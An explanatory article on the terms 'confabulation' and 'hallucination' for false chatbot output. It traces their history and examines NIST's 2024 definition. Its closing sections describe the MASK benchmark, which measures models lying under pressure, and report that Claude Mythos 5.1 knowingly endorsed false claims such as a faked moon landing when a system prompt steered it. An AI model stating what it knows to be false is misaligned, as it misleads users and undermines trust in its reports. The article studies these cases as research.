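# Confabulation in generative AI: what the term covers and whether it is the right word

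## What did "confabulation" and "hallucination" mean before chatbots?

Chatbots sometimes produce false statements in the same fluent, assured prose as true ones. In an early example, a user asked ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, about the Canadian religion scholar Harold Coward's "idea of dynamic canonicity". ChatGPT replied that Coward had written a book called *Dynamic Canonicity: A Model for Biblical and Theological Interpretation*, and summarized its supposed argument that religious principles constantly change. Coward wrote no such book, but when the user pressed the point, ChatGPT repeatedly replied that it was real.

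Most people call an answer like this a hallucination, while others call it a fabrication or just an error. Some prefer "confabulation", a word from neurology that NIST, the US standards agency, has adopted and broadened to cover more than invented facts. Both "hallucination" and "confabulation" had medical meanings long before anyone applied them to software, and computing researchers had used both for decades before ChatGPT. For much of that time, researchers used them to describe things they wanted their systems to do.

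### How a language model writes

A chatbot runs on a language model, which developers train to predict the next piece of text. These pieces, called tokens, include short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. To write a reply, the software splits the text so far into tokens. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. After "Oxford University", for instance, "Press" might get a high probability and "banana" one very close to zero.

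The next step is sampling, in which the software draws one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. It then repeats the calculation on the longer text until it draws a special token that marks the end of the reply. The probability of a complete reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Developers can adjust how random the draw is with a setting called temperature. If two candidates have probabilities of 80% and 20%, halving the temperature changes them to about 94% and 6%, while doubling it changes them to about 67% and 33%. At the lowest setting, the software always takes the most likely token.

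The prompt is what the user types. The context is all the text available to the model when it writes, including the prompt, the developer's instructions, any supplied documents or search results, and the conversation so far. The model's earlier replies are part of that conversation, so they can influence later ones. Anything outside the context can affect a reply only through what training left in the model's internal settings. The model writes a citation the same way it writes everything else, producing the author's name, the title and the year one token at a time.

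### The medical meanings

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, such as hearing a voice in a silent room. An illusion is a mistaken perception of something that is there, as when a coat on a door looks like a man. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, a philosophical paper on memory, draws a parallel in which confabulation is to misremembering roughly what hallucination is to illusion.

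Confabulation concerns memory and the accounts people give of themselves. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, a report on a clinical trial, defines it as the production of false memories without intention to deceive. Patients feel strongly that they are right, resist correction, and may act on their false memories. *Stranger than Fiction* gives the example of Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who sincerely gives false answers about his family. He correctly says that he is married with four children, but when asked how long he has been married, he says four months, when it has been thirty years. Asked how he came to have four children in four months, he defends his first false answer with another, that the children are adopted.

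Henry's answers came in response to questions, which makes them provoked confabulations. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* distinguishes these from spontaneous confabulations, which arise without outside prompting. For example, a patient might get dressed for a job she left twenty years ago, though nobody has asked her about work. Sergei Korsakoff described false memories in amnesic patients in the late nineteenth century, and in 1901 Karl Bonhoeffer separated dream-like spontaneous confabulations from what he called confabulations of embarrassment, in which a patient seems to cover a gap in memory. Michael Kopelman later introduced the labels "provoked" and "spontaneous", which are now the most common, according to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a systematic review.

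Gap-filling later drew writers on chatbots to the word "confabulation", though it explains only some of the cases in patients. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, a review of theories of confabulation, accepts that a wish to fill gaps or avoid embarrassment may explain some of the false statements patients make in conversation. But studies of patients found no link between gap-filling and the spontaneous confabulations that patients act on.

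Researchers also disagree about whether a confabulation has to be false. Many standard definitions require it. George Talland described a confabulation as a "false verbal statement about facts", a phrase broad enough to leave out memory. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* objects that the same faulty process can produce a true account or a false one. If Henry had happened to say "thirty years" with no more memory of his marriage than before, his answer would have been correct, but the process would have been the same. Anyone persuaded by this will define confabulation by how an account is produced. Identifying a confabulation then requires evidence about that process, whereas a definition based on falsity only requires comparing the answer with the facts.

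### Confabulation in neural networks

Computing took up "confabulation" through research on artificial memory. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network of simple units, each set to plus or minus, that could recover a stored pattern from a damaged copy. The network stores patterns in the links between units. In the basic version, the strength of each link is the number of stored patterns in which its two units agree, minus the number in which they differ. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a partial or noisy version, and the units update one at a time, each taking the sign of the weighted sum of all the others, until no unit changes. The resulting pattern is stable, and so is each stored pattern if the network holds few enough of them.

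Storing patterns also makes other, unintended patterns stable. Suppose a network of eight units stores three patterns: eight pluses; four pluses followed by four minuses; and pairs of pluses alternating with pairs of minuses. All three are stable, but so is a pattern nobody stored, six pluses followed by two minuses. At each position, this extra pattern has the value that most of the stored patterns have there, and the links that preserve them also preserve it.

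In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) used the psychological term "confabulation" for such patterns. On their account, a genuine memory is stable because the network adjusted its links when that pattern occurred before, whereas a confabulation is stable because of the adjustments that stored several other patterns. They wrote that, to the person remembering, a confabulation "may be indistinguishable from the real thing". They did not regard this as a defect of the model, since human memory also blurs recall and plausible reconstruction. They thought people found this surprising only because they pictured memory as a filing cabinet. The overlap between memories is also useful because it lets a network generalise. For example, learning that chimpanzees like onions automatically raises its estimate that gorillas do.

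Others tried to use the effect. In the 1990s the inventor Stephen Thaler disturbed networks with noise and simulated cell death, then used other networks to pick out the resulting patterns that looked useful. The engineer Robert Hecht-Nielsen proposed that confabulation is the basis of all thinking. He announced the theory in 2005 and published a book on it, *Confabulation Theory: The Mechanism of Thought*, in 2007. According to the theory, the brain produces every thought by scoring candidates on how much support they get from what came before and selecting the one with the highest score.

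Hecht-Nielsen's demonstrations resemble what chatbots do now, in that his software continued a text from its context. It extended the words "But the other" with "semifinal match between fourth-seeded". When it was first given a sentence about Japan manufacturing consumer products, it extended the same three words with "executives included well-known companies". Hecht-Nielsen called this process confabulation whether the result was true, false or neither, whereas the medical sense of the word implies that something has gone wrong.

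### Hallucination in computer vision

"Hallucination" entered computing through related work. Eric Mjolsness, a doctoral student of Hopfield's at the California Institute of Technology, wanted a network that could clean up fingerprint images, in which sweat pores leave holes in the ridges and smudges form false bridges between them. His thesis, *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination* (Mjolsness, 1986), split the task into two stages. In the first, called "hallucination", the network had to produce clean, fingerprint-like stripes from random input. In the second, he would modify the network so that a real, noisy print led to the nearest clean one. This use of "hallucination" is fairly close to the medical meaning, since the ridges appeared without a real fingerprint as input, but here the effect was intended. The second stage worked for one-dimensional slices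 of a print, but Mjolsness did not achieve a satisfactory two-dimensional network. Sources that date the term to 1986 use the year of the degree, but he submitted the thesis on 2 September 1985.

*Hallucinating Faces*, a technical report from September 1999 (Baker and Kanade, 1999), described a way to sharpen the tiny faces that surveillance cameras record. A conference paper with the same title (Baker and Kanade, 2000) explains that, at each position in a blurred face, the algorithm finds the training face that looks most similar there and borrows its fine detail. It then solves for the large image that best fits both the borrowed detail and the original pixels. From three slightly shifted copies of a face measuring 12 by 16 pixels, it built one of 96 by 128 that showed eyebrows and lips, although the input held little evidence of them.

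Baker and Kanade could check these hallucinations, because they had made the small test images by shrinking large ones. With around 5,000 training samples, their method almost never did worse on faces than a standard way of enlarging images. On random images it made little difference, and on a mixed set, mostly outdoor scenes, it did worse than the standard method. They also acknowledged that the process adds no new information about the person in the picture. It guesses an eyebrow, for example, from other people's eyebrows, and the guess is good as long as the picture shows a face.

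### Hallucination as a fault

"Hallucination" acquired its present, unfavourable sense in work on language. Machine translation researchers were using it for a type of failure in the 2000s. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy wrote that a small language model of his had "hallucinated" a link in a citation, which is similar to the Coward case seven years later.

*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) is the translation paper that later work most often builds on. It applied the term to translations "completely untethered from the source material" and described a method for provoking them by changing the input sentence. (Dates for this paper vary between 2017 and 2019; Google's research page gives 2018.) *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the original notion of hallucination to this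 work. That seems fair as an account of the research that led to today's usage, but by 2018 the word had been used in computing for more than thirty years.

*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) placed hallucinations at the extreme end of translation errors, so not every bad translation qualified. The paper also studied "natural" hallucinations, which occur without anyone tampering with the input, and connected them to particular kinds of noise in the training data. In a detached hallucination, the translation has nothing to do with the meaning of the original. In an oscillatory one, it gets stuck repeating a phrase. The repetition is easy to spot, but a detached hallucination may read perfectly well, and a reader who does not know the source language has no way to notice it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language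 Generation* (2022) connects this danger to the near-human fluency of neural translation.

Researchers working on automatic summarization then adopted the term and gave it a stricter definition. According to Liu and colleagues, a summary contained a hallucination if the input document didn't support every part of it, even if the unsupported part was true. Researchers came to distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts.

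### Faithfulness and factuality

The standard in translation and summarising is faithfulness, which means that the output agrees with the supplied source, whether or not the source is true. Liu and colleagues give the example of a news article about a fictional company, TechCorp, with quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion against the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. A summary stating that TechCorp beat expectations is unfaithful, and a reader can tell this from the article alone.

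Factuality is agreement between the output and the facts of the world. In another of their examples, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and the model answers Haruki Murakami, but the winner was Jon Fosse. No source document was supplied, so the answer can only be checked against the record of what happened. An output can also be faithful without being factual. If the TechCorp article had got the revenue wrong, a faithful summary would have repeated the error.

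As language models improved and people began to ask them questions directly, without supplying a source, "hallucination" drifted from the first standard towards the second. Meta used the word in the new sense in July 2021, when it warned that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 was prone to hallucinations, which it explained as "confident statements that are not true". On 15 November 2022 the company released Galactica, a language model for scientific work, with a notice that such models "are prone to hallucinate text". When asked to draft a paper on creating avatars, Galactica cited a paper that did not exist and attributed it to a real researcher in the area. Meta withdrew Galactica after two days, and OpenAI released ChatGPT later that month.

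## How does the US standards agency define confabulation?

By 2024 researchers were using "hallucination" both for summaries that strayed from their source and for false answers to questions. In its list of AI risks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used "confabulation" instead, and defined it broadly enough to cover both problems as well as systems that contradict themselves.

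NIST defines confabulation in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), released on 26 July 2024. The profile is a companion to NIST's general framework of January 2023, which advises organisations on managing risks from AI. President Biden requested the profile in an executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the profile has stayed in place. Compliance is voluntary, so organisations may define confabulation differently.

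NIST includes confabulation in a list of twelve risks that generative AI either creates or makes worse, alongside others such as leaks of private data, environmental damage and help with building chemical or nuclear weapons. In a footnote, NIST suggests a way to group the twelve, partly borrowed from an international scientific report on AI safety that the UK government published. It places confabulation among the technical risks, or "risk from malfunction". Deliberately using a chatbot to write propaganda falls under a different risk, which NIST calls information integrity. The two risks can overlap, since a confabulation may spread as unintended misinformation.

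### A short definition and a long one

NIST defines confabulation twice. In its list of risks, the term means the "production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" by which users "may be misled or deceived". So the content has to be false, the system has to state it confidently, and it has to be able to mislead someone, even if nobody believes it. ChatGPT's answer about Harold Coward's non-existent book meets all three conditions.

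Section 2.2 of the profile gives the longer definition, which begins in much the same way, with false content that a system confidently presents in response to prompts. NIST then adds outputs that "diverge from the prompts or other input" and outputs that "contradict previously generated statements in the same context". A reader has to check false content against the world, prompt-divergent output against the user's instruction and any material supplied with it, and self-contradictory output against what the system wrote earlier.

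NIST does not repeat the falsity and confidence conditions for the two additions. Suppose a user asks for a three-sentence summary and the system writes five sentences, all accurate. Under a literal reading of section 2.2, this is a confabulation because the output diverges from the prompt. The entry in the list would exclude it because the summary contains nothing false and would deceive nobody. NIST probably did not have such a case in mind, but it covers both additions in one sentence and gives no separate example of either.

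NIST's one detailed example of harm could be classified in two ways. A system summarises a patient's records wrongly, and doctors who believe the summary make the wrong diagnosis or recommend the wrong treatment. NIST presents this as a case of people trusting false content. But the summary also departs from the records, so someone could find the error by checking it against them, without examining the patient.

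NIST also mentions "confabulated logic or citations", which appear to justify an answer and so encourage people to trust it. For instance, a model may give a wrong answer and list the steps by which it supposedly reached it. This part of the definition is closest to the medical cases, in which the patient Henry defended one false statement about his family with another. Another of NIST's examples is a system that falsely claims to be human or to have human traits. This example would fit equally well under "human-AI configuration", NIST's name for the risk that people will treat these systems as human or rely on them too much.

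In a footnote, NIST limits the definition for other media, saying that confabulated falsehoods are mostly a problem in text and that in audio, images and video "creative generation of non-factual content can be a desired behavior". A user may want a picture of a dragon, for example. The footnote makes no similar allowance for written fiction.

The practical advice in the profile is much narrower than the definition. NIST tags each suggested action with the risks it addresses, and 18 of the actions are tagged "Confabulation". Most of these are general good practice, such as testing systems in real-world conditions, recording errors and near-misses, and not judging a system's abilities from anecdotes. Only one specifies a kind of output to check, which is sources and citations. None mentions departures from the prompt or self-contradiction, two of the three things NIST counts as confabulation,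 so an organisation could follow all 18 without testing for either. The actions on fact-checking and on comparing outputs with known correct answers are tagged for information integrity instead.

### What changed between April and July 2024

NIST published a draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* profile (2024) on 29 April and accepted comments until 2 June. The draft's section on confabulation differs from the final version in several places.

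The change with the widest effect was adding prompts to the definition. The April version covered outputs that "diverge from the source input", where "source" suggests the older standard of faithfulness. In July NIST replaced "the source input" with "the prompts or other input". A prompt contains instructions as well as material, so the final wording also covers a system that reports the material accurately but ignores what the user asked for. The five-sentence summary counts as a confabulation only because of this change.

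NIST also changed its account of the cause between the draft and the final text. The draft said that confabulations are "not an inherent flaw of language models themselves" and attributed them to pre-training, the initial training in next-word prediction. This distinction is odd, because a language model without pre-training cannot write anything intelligible. In the final text, NIST calls confabulations "a natural result of the way generative models are designed" and explains that the models approximate the statistical patterns of their training data. It also added a link to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a mathematical paper by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. It is debatable whether "natural result" is right for all three kinds of output, because in its explanation NIST mentions outputs that are "factually inaccurate or internally inconsistent" but not outputs that depart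 from the prompt.

NIST removed a phrase that implied a purpose from the opening sentence. In the April draft, systems produced false content "to meet the programmed objective of fulfilling a user's prompt", whereas in the final July text they produce it "in response to prompts". After the list of what confabulation includes, NIST also changed "this phenomenon" to "these phenomena" in the statement that confabulation is also called hallucination. The plural suits a definition that lists several things without stating what they have in common, but little can be concluded from it, especially as the section still begins by calling confabulation "a phenomenon".

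NIST also became more guarded about the rival words. In a footnote to the draft, it said that "hallucination" and "fabrication" can anthropomorphize generative AI, meaning that they attribute human characteristics to it, and described this as a risk in itself. In the final version, the same footnote begins "Some commenters have noted", which attributes the objection to other people, although writers tend to use "noted" for things they accept. The objection was in the draft before the public could comment on it, but it may still have come from outside NIST, which had already consulted a public working group and issued a request for information. NIST also cut a sentence from the main text of the draft that attributed a stronger objection to unnamed others, who thought the words implied consciousness and an intention to deceive. Neither version applies the objection to "confabulation", which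 is itself a word for a symptom in human patients.

Other edits made the section somewhat more cautious about how common the problem is. NIST dropped the draft's remark that research showed confabulated content to be "abundant" and moved to a footnote a statement that legal confabulations are pervasive. It also added the clause about users being misled and the example of a system that claims to be human.

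### Where the three parts probably came from

NIST does not explain why it grouped these three kinds of output together, but the links in the draft suggest an answer. The section on confabulation links, in order, to a paper on false answers about the law, a survey of hallucination research, and a medical journal article entitled *Hallucination or Confabulation?* These links follow the order of the text. The sentence about divergence and contradiction is between the remarks on legal confabulations and anthropomorphism, so the survey was probably meant to support it. In the final version, NIST removed the link to the survey but kept the survey in its list of references.

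Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* that the meaning of "hallucination" has expanded considerably because people use language models for so many different tasks. Their survey, which first appeared online in 2023 and in a journal in December 2025, divides hallucinations into input-conflicting, context-conflicting and fact-conflicting types, which correspond to the three parts of NIST's definition.

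| Kind of output | Zhang and colleagues | NIST draft, April 2024 | NIST final text, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-divergent | "diverges from the user input" | "diverge from the source input" | "diverge from the prompts or other input" |
| Self-contradictory | "contradicts previously generated context" | "contradict previously generated statements in the same context" | unchanged |
| False content | "misaligns with established world knowledge" | "erroneous or false content" | unchanged |

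The survey's wording here comes from the journal version, which is later than NIST's text, so the shared verbs are weaker evidence than the shared structure. The survey still seems the most likely source of the three parts. *Hallucination or Confabulation?* may be the source of the name, since NIST's draft cited it when discussing what was wrong with "hallucination". If both guesses are right, NIST applied a medical term to a classification of hallucinations from computer science.

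Zhang and colleagues illustrate each type with a short exchange. In the input-conflicting example, a user asks for a summary of a passage that begins "My friend Hill and I love playing basketball together". In the model's summary, the friend is named Lucas. The summary is otherwise good, and only someone who has the original passage can tell that the name is wrong.

In the context-conflicting example, a user asks about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league. The model describes the commissioner, Adam Silver, and his concern for the welfare of players. It then says that "Stern's words and actions" clash with that concern, replacing Silver with his predecessor, David Stern. The reader can tell from the answer alone that something is wrong.

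In the fact-conflicting example, a user asks a model to name the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal. The model names Queen Urraca of Castile, who was his wife. His mother was Dulce of Barcelona. The answer is plausible enough to mislead anyone who doesn't already know this, and nothing in the question or the rest of the answer shows that it is wrong.

The survey is more specific than NIST about the user's input. Zhang and colleagues divide it into the task instruction, such as a request for a summary, and the task input, such as the document to summarise. When an output conflicts with the instruction, they think the model has usually misunderstood what the user wanted. A conflict with the document is hallucination in the sense familiar from translation and summarising. NIST's final wording covers both kinds of conflict, so on this point it is closer to the survey than the earlier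 wording was, even though NIST had dropped the link.

The word "conflicting" is also used loosely. In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. The model answered "Eihei-ji", which the paragraphs did not mention. They call this a clear case of input-conflicting hallucination because the source never gave this detail, but a source that omits the detail is different from one that names another temple. Researchers who study summarisation would have called the answer an extrinsic hallucination, and such an answer may be true.

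The survey and the NIST definition differ on claims that nobody can check. Zhang and colleagues count all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting because they want a clear and workable standard. They admit that this includes some harmless outputs, such as an idea for a research paper, and that other researchers disagree. NIST requires the content to be erroneous or false, so a claim that is merely impossible to verify would not count as confabulation.

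Zhang and colleagues also list problems they do not count as hallucination. One is ambiguity, as when a user asks for the capital of France and the model replies "The capital of a European country". Another is incompleteness, as in an answer that promises four steps for changing a tyre but gives only two. They also exclude social bias and unhelpful replies such as "Sorry, I don't know". NIST sets no such limits for confabulation. Its phrase about diverging from the prompt could cover the evasive answer about France, and the missing steps for changing a tyre are hard to reconcile with the promise of four.

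Other researchers use the same three types, though not always with the same meanings. *OnionEval* (2025), a paper on testing small language models, defines them much as the survey does, with context-conflicting hallucination as an inconsistency within the model's own outputs. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) keeps the names but defines a context-conflicting hallucination as one that contradicts contextual information "provided by the user". The Silver and Stern answer does not fit this definition, which also overlaps heavily with input-conflicting hallucination. NIST avoids this confusion by specifying statements that the system itself generated.

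Both papers and the survey concentrate on factual errors. Zhang and colleagues explain that earlier research had already studied the other two types at length, that factual errors do more damage in practice, and that they are harder to deal with because there is no single authoritative source to check them against. NIST's suggested actions also focus mainly on factual errors.

### The definition since 2024

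NIST has not replaced the 2024 definition. In June 2026 the web page for its *AI Risk Management Framework* carried a notice that the agency was revising the general framework of 2023, but the only generative AI profile on the page was still the one from July 2024. In April 2026 NIST had released a concept note for another profile, on AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. The agency's main AI page still listed the framework at the end of September 2026.

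"Confabulation" is not the standard official term everywhere. In guidance from January 2024, six months before NIST's final text, Australia's cyber security agency listed the problem as "generative AI hallucinations". NIST gives "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as the colloquial names in both of its definitions, presumably because many readers would not otherwise recognise the problem.

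## When is a false answer a confabulation, and when is it a mistake, a lie or fiction?

ChatGPT's answer about Harold Coward's non-existent book clearly fits the first part of NIST's definition, since it is false, confident and could mislead. Many other false answers are harder to classify, for example because they were true a few months ago or because the user asked for a story.

### Old facts, copied errors and slips

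Suppose a model's training data end in June, and in December a user asks it who runs a ministry. The model names a minister who resigned in September. Under NIST's wording this is a confabulation, since the answer is false when the user reads it and the definition makes no exception for content that used to be true. The answer would have been correct if the model had added "as of June". Zhang and colleagues seem to agree with NIST, because they list outdated training text among the causes of hallucination. But most people would expect a confabulation to be something made up, and the model did not make up this answer.

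Training text also contains popular misconceptions, and a model may repeat them. Researchers measure this with TruthfulQA, a test from 2022. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that TruthfulQA scores first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated misconceptions more often, then rose in still larger models. A model that repeats a misconception may be reproducing its training text accurately. NIST's definition still covers the answer, because it depends on whether the answer is true, not whether it matches the training data. Researchers who require a confabulation to be arbitrary as well as false would exclude it.

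A system that searches the web can also pick up an error after training. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes how Google's AI Overview, which writes summaries for search results, cited an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers. The article was real, but the system treated the joke as fact. The result was false, confident and capable of misleading people, so it meets NIST's conditions.

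An arithmetic mistake also meets these criteria. If a model gives 17 × 24 as 398 instead of 408, the answer is "erroneous or false", and someone might rely on it. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on hallucination, also includes reasoning errors, which it groups with self-contradictions as "logical inconsistencies". Its example of a simple factual error is a model dating the start of Joe Biden's presidency to 2020, the year he won the election, instead of January 2021, when he took office.

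Nobody would say that a pupil who made either error had confabulated. But NIST has no separate category for plain mistakes, so it counts any false answer as confabulation, whatever the cause, if the system states it confidently and it could mislead someone. This makes the definition easy to apply, since a checker needs only the answer and the facts.

### Answers that are true by luck

Li and colleagues go further than NIST and count some true answers as hallucinations. They define a hallucination as any response outside the set of acceptable answers to a question. They then add a special case, "procedural hallucination", in which everything the model states is true but the model reached it through faulty reasoning or without support in its training data. Formally, a response is a procedural hallucination if all its statements are true but no true statement in the training data supports any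 of them. They argue that such an answer is right only by coincidence, so it gives no reason to trust the system next time.

Suppose a model states a birthday for each of 365 obscure people it has no information about. On average, one will be right. Under NIST's definition, the other 364 are confabulations. Li and colleagues would count all 365, because the model produced the correct date in the same way as the wrong ones. The dispute resembles the one about Henry, the patient who might have said "thirty years" without remembering his marriage. A lucky guess is good enough for a user who only wants to know someone's birthday, but a developer judging the system's reliability should treat it like the other 364.

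The procedural definition is difficult to use. Outsiders rarely have access to the training data, and the formula applies to each training item separately. Suppose one document says that Anna is taller than Ben and another says that Ben is taller than Carl. A model that concludes that Anna is taller than Carl has reasoned correctly, but neither document alone supports the conclusion, so it would count as a hallucination under the formula. The special case also conflicts with the general definition, because a true and relevant answer would normally belong to *F*(*q*).

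NIST's definition indirectly covers some answers that are right by luck. If a model gives the right birthday but cites a newspaper article that does not exist, the citation is false content.

### Claims that nobody can check

NIST requires a confabulation to be false, while Zhang and colleagues count all unverifiable content. These definitions are closer than they look, because a claim can be false even if nobody can prove it. Suppose a model states exactly what a certain medieval farmer ate on a certain day, and no record survives. The claim is very probably false, and so very probably a confabulation in NIST's sense, but no test could confirm this. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by counting the claim anyway. They could probably exclude research ideas, their example of a harmless output, without giving up their rule, because an idea for a paper is a suggestion rather than a factual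 claim that needs verifying.

Answers to scientific questions that experts have not settled are harder to classify. Shao defines misinformation as content that contradicts the best available evidence. This is more practical here than a test of truth, because nobody yet knows which answers are false. The farmer's dinner would not count under this definition, because it contradicts no evidence. An answer to an unsettled question can also misrepresent the state of the evidence. If a model writes that scientists agree on something they are still arguing about, a reader can already check that claim. NIST deals with some of these cases under information integrity, where it mentions content that does not "acknowledge uncertainties".

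### Bad answers that are not false

A confabulation must be false, which also separates it from the four other problems that Zhang and colleagues distinguish from hallucination. The ambiguous answer about the capital of France is useless but not false, whereas "London is the capital of France" would be a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may give incomplete answers, such as the tyre instructions that stop halfway, because they copy the abbreviated style of conversational training text or fail to retrieve all the relevant details from a long context.

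Their example of bias is a model that describes a typical elementary school teacher as a patient, nurturing woman. Most elementary school teachers in the United States are women, so the description is hard to call false, and the objection is to the stereotype. NIST lists harmful bias as a separate risk. The remaining problem is under-informativeness, as when a model asked to introduce the most popular task in language processing in 2022 replies that it doesn't know and suggests a search engine. Such a reply is usually unhelpful rather than untrue, but if the same model answers correctly when the user rephrases the question, "I don't know" was arguably false as well.

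### What "confident" means

NIST refers to content that is "confidently stated" and that systems "confidently present", so the condition seems to concern how an answer reads. Strictly, this could mean that the text has to sound assured, for example by including a word like "certainly", or more loosely, that it only has to lack a hedge. If a model answers the question about Afonso II's mother with the single word "Urraca", the answer has no hedge but doesn't sound very assured, so only the looser reading clearly covers it. That reading fits NIST's purpose better, because a wrong name can mislead people without any emphasis.

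A hedged guess, such as "It may have been Urraca, but I'm not sure", is not a confabulation on either reading, provided the hedge is about that particular claim. If a general notice that AI can make mistakes were enough, the many chatbots that display one could never confabulate. Shao points out that the effect of such notices on public trust is unknown.

Researchers often use "confidence" for the probability that the model computes, which may not match how confident the wording sounds. Suppose a model invents a book title eight tokens long, and each token has a probability of 50%. The probability of the whole title is then 0.5^8, or about 0.4%, but the finished sentence sounds as confident as any other. A low probability doesn't show that the answer is a guess, because there may be dozens of ways to word a true answer, and each gets only a share of the probability.

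Calibration is how closely a system's confidence, whichever kind researchers measure, matches how often it is right. Good calibration helps users judge how far to rely on a system. If a system expresses 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and 90 of them are correct, it is perfectly calibrated, but the ten false answers it gave with high confidence would still be confabulations under NIST's definition.

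The AA-Omniscience benchmark gives a rough idea of how well current models judge their own knowledge. Models can decline to answer, though they aren't asked to state their confidence. In the version reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model answers questions on 41 topics without searching the web. It gains a point for a correct answer, loses one for an incorrect answer and scores zero if it abstains, so answering raises its expected score only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

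*Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall but only 15th for declining to answer rather than answering wrongly. In September 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, and so gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, was 0.57, slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. Models with the same net score can differ widely in how many false answers they give. A model could score 0.57 by getting 57% of the questions right and declining the rest, or by answering every question and getting 21.5% wrong.

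### Stories and jokes

If a user asks for a story about a detective on Mars, almost every sentence in it will be false as a report of events. The story is not a confabulation under NIST's short definition, because it is unlikely to mislead a user who asked for fiction. The longer definition doesn't mention misleading users, but it requires the system to present false content confidently, and a system writing a story doesn't present the events as fact. NIST's footnote on creative content covers only images, audio and video, but a sensible reading of either definition exempts written fiction too.

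Background details in fiction are harder to classify. Suppose a user asks for a short story set during a real battle and the model puts the battle in the wrong year. Readers know that the hero is invented, but many would trust the date. The wrong date could therefore count as a confabulation within the fiction, unless the user wanted an alternate history.

The condition that users "may be misled" excludes little besides fiction and obvious jokes. A false answer can meet this condition without fooling everyone, and Zhang and colleagues report that even experts in medicine and law find some hallucinations hard to spot. Shao cites research in which people based their trust in AI on its fluency, tone and apparent authority, but adds that researchers still need to test whether hallucinations are especially persuasive.

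### Lies

The medical definition rules out an intention to deceive, but NIST's does not mention what the system believes or intends. A deliberate lie by a chatbot would therefore fit NIST's definition, because it would be false and confident and could mislead the user.

Ren and colleagues built their benchmark, MASK, to separate lies from mistakes. They define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made with the intention that the listener accept it, and an inaccuracy as a false belief. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a 2026 account of one person's attempt to repeat the study, points out that an answer can therefore be wrong but honest, or right but dishonest. For example, a model that named Urraca whenever someone asked neutrally about Afonso II's mother would be making an honest mistake. If it then named Dulce, the correct answer,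 to deceive someone, it would be answering dishonestly.

MASK contains 1,500 test cases, most of them built around a fact that testers can check, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers ask the model about it three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no claims they also ask two related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief on the matter. Separately, they give the model a prompt that creates a reason to say something false, for instance by asking it to draft a press statement. Another language model identifies the claim made in each response, and a program compares the claim made under pressure with the belief. Ren and colleagues also labelled 150 cases by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

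They tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model with detailed results was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, because many responses were evasive or the model had no consistent belief. These cases do not count as lies, so they raise the "honesty score", the percentage of cases without a lie. On Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard based on 500 unpublished cases, they make up roughly 25% to 35% of the total, depending on the model. This limits the benchmark's use for studying confabulation. A model that gives a different answer each time looks more like a patient filling a gap in memory than like a liar, but MASK records it as not having lied.

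Ren and colleagues also compared 27 models by the computing power used to train them. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). These models also differ in many other ways, such as their training data and later fine-tuning, so computing power may not be the cause. Still, the result suggests that developers can reduce false beliefs without reducing lies.

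Some later models do much better. In "thinking" mode, Claude Sonnet 4 has an honesty score of about 95% on the Scale Labs leaderboard, compared with about 82% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model did better than any other Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty. In the 2026 replication, most of the seven newer models followed the old pattern, but two were far more honest than their computing power would predict.

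The improvement has not been steady. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when the system prompt (the developer's instructions) steered it towards such claims. In its written reasoning, it identified the claims as false but went along with them, partly because it judged the requests to be "low-harm". These answers are not mistakes, since the model had the correct information and used it in its reasoning, but it is less clear whether they are lies or a performance.

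### Role-play and belief

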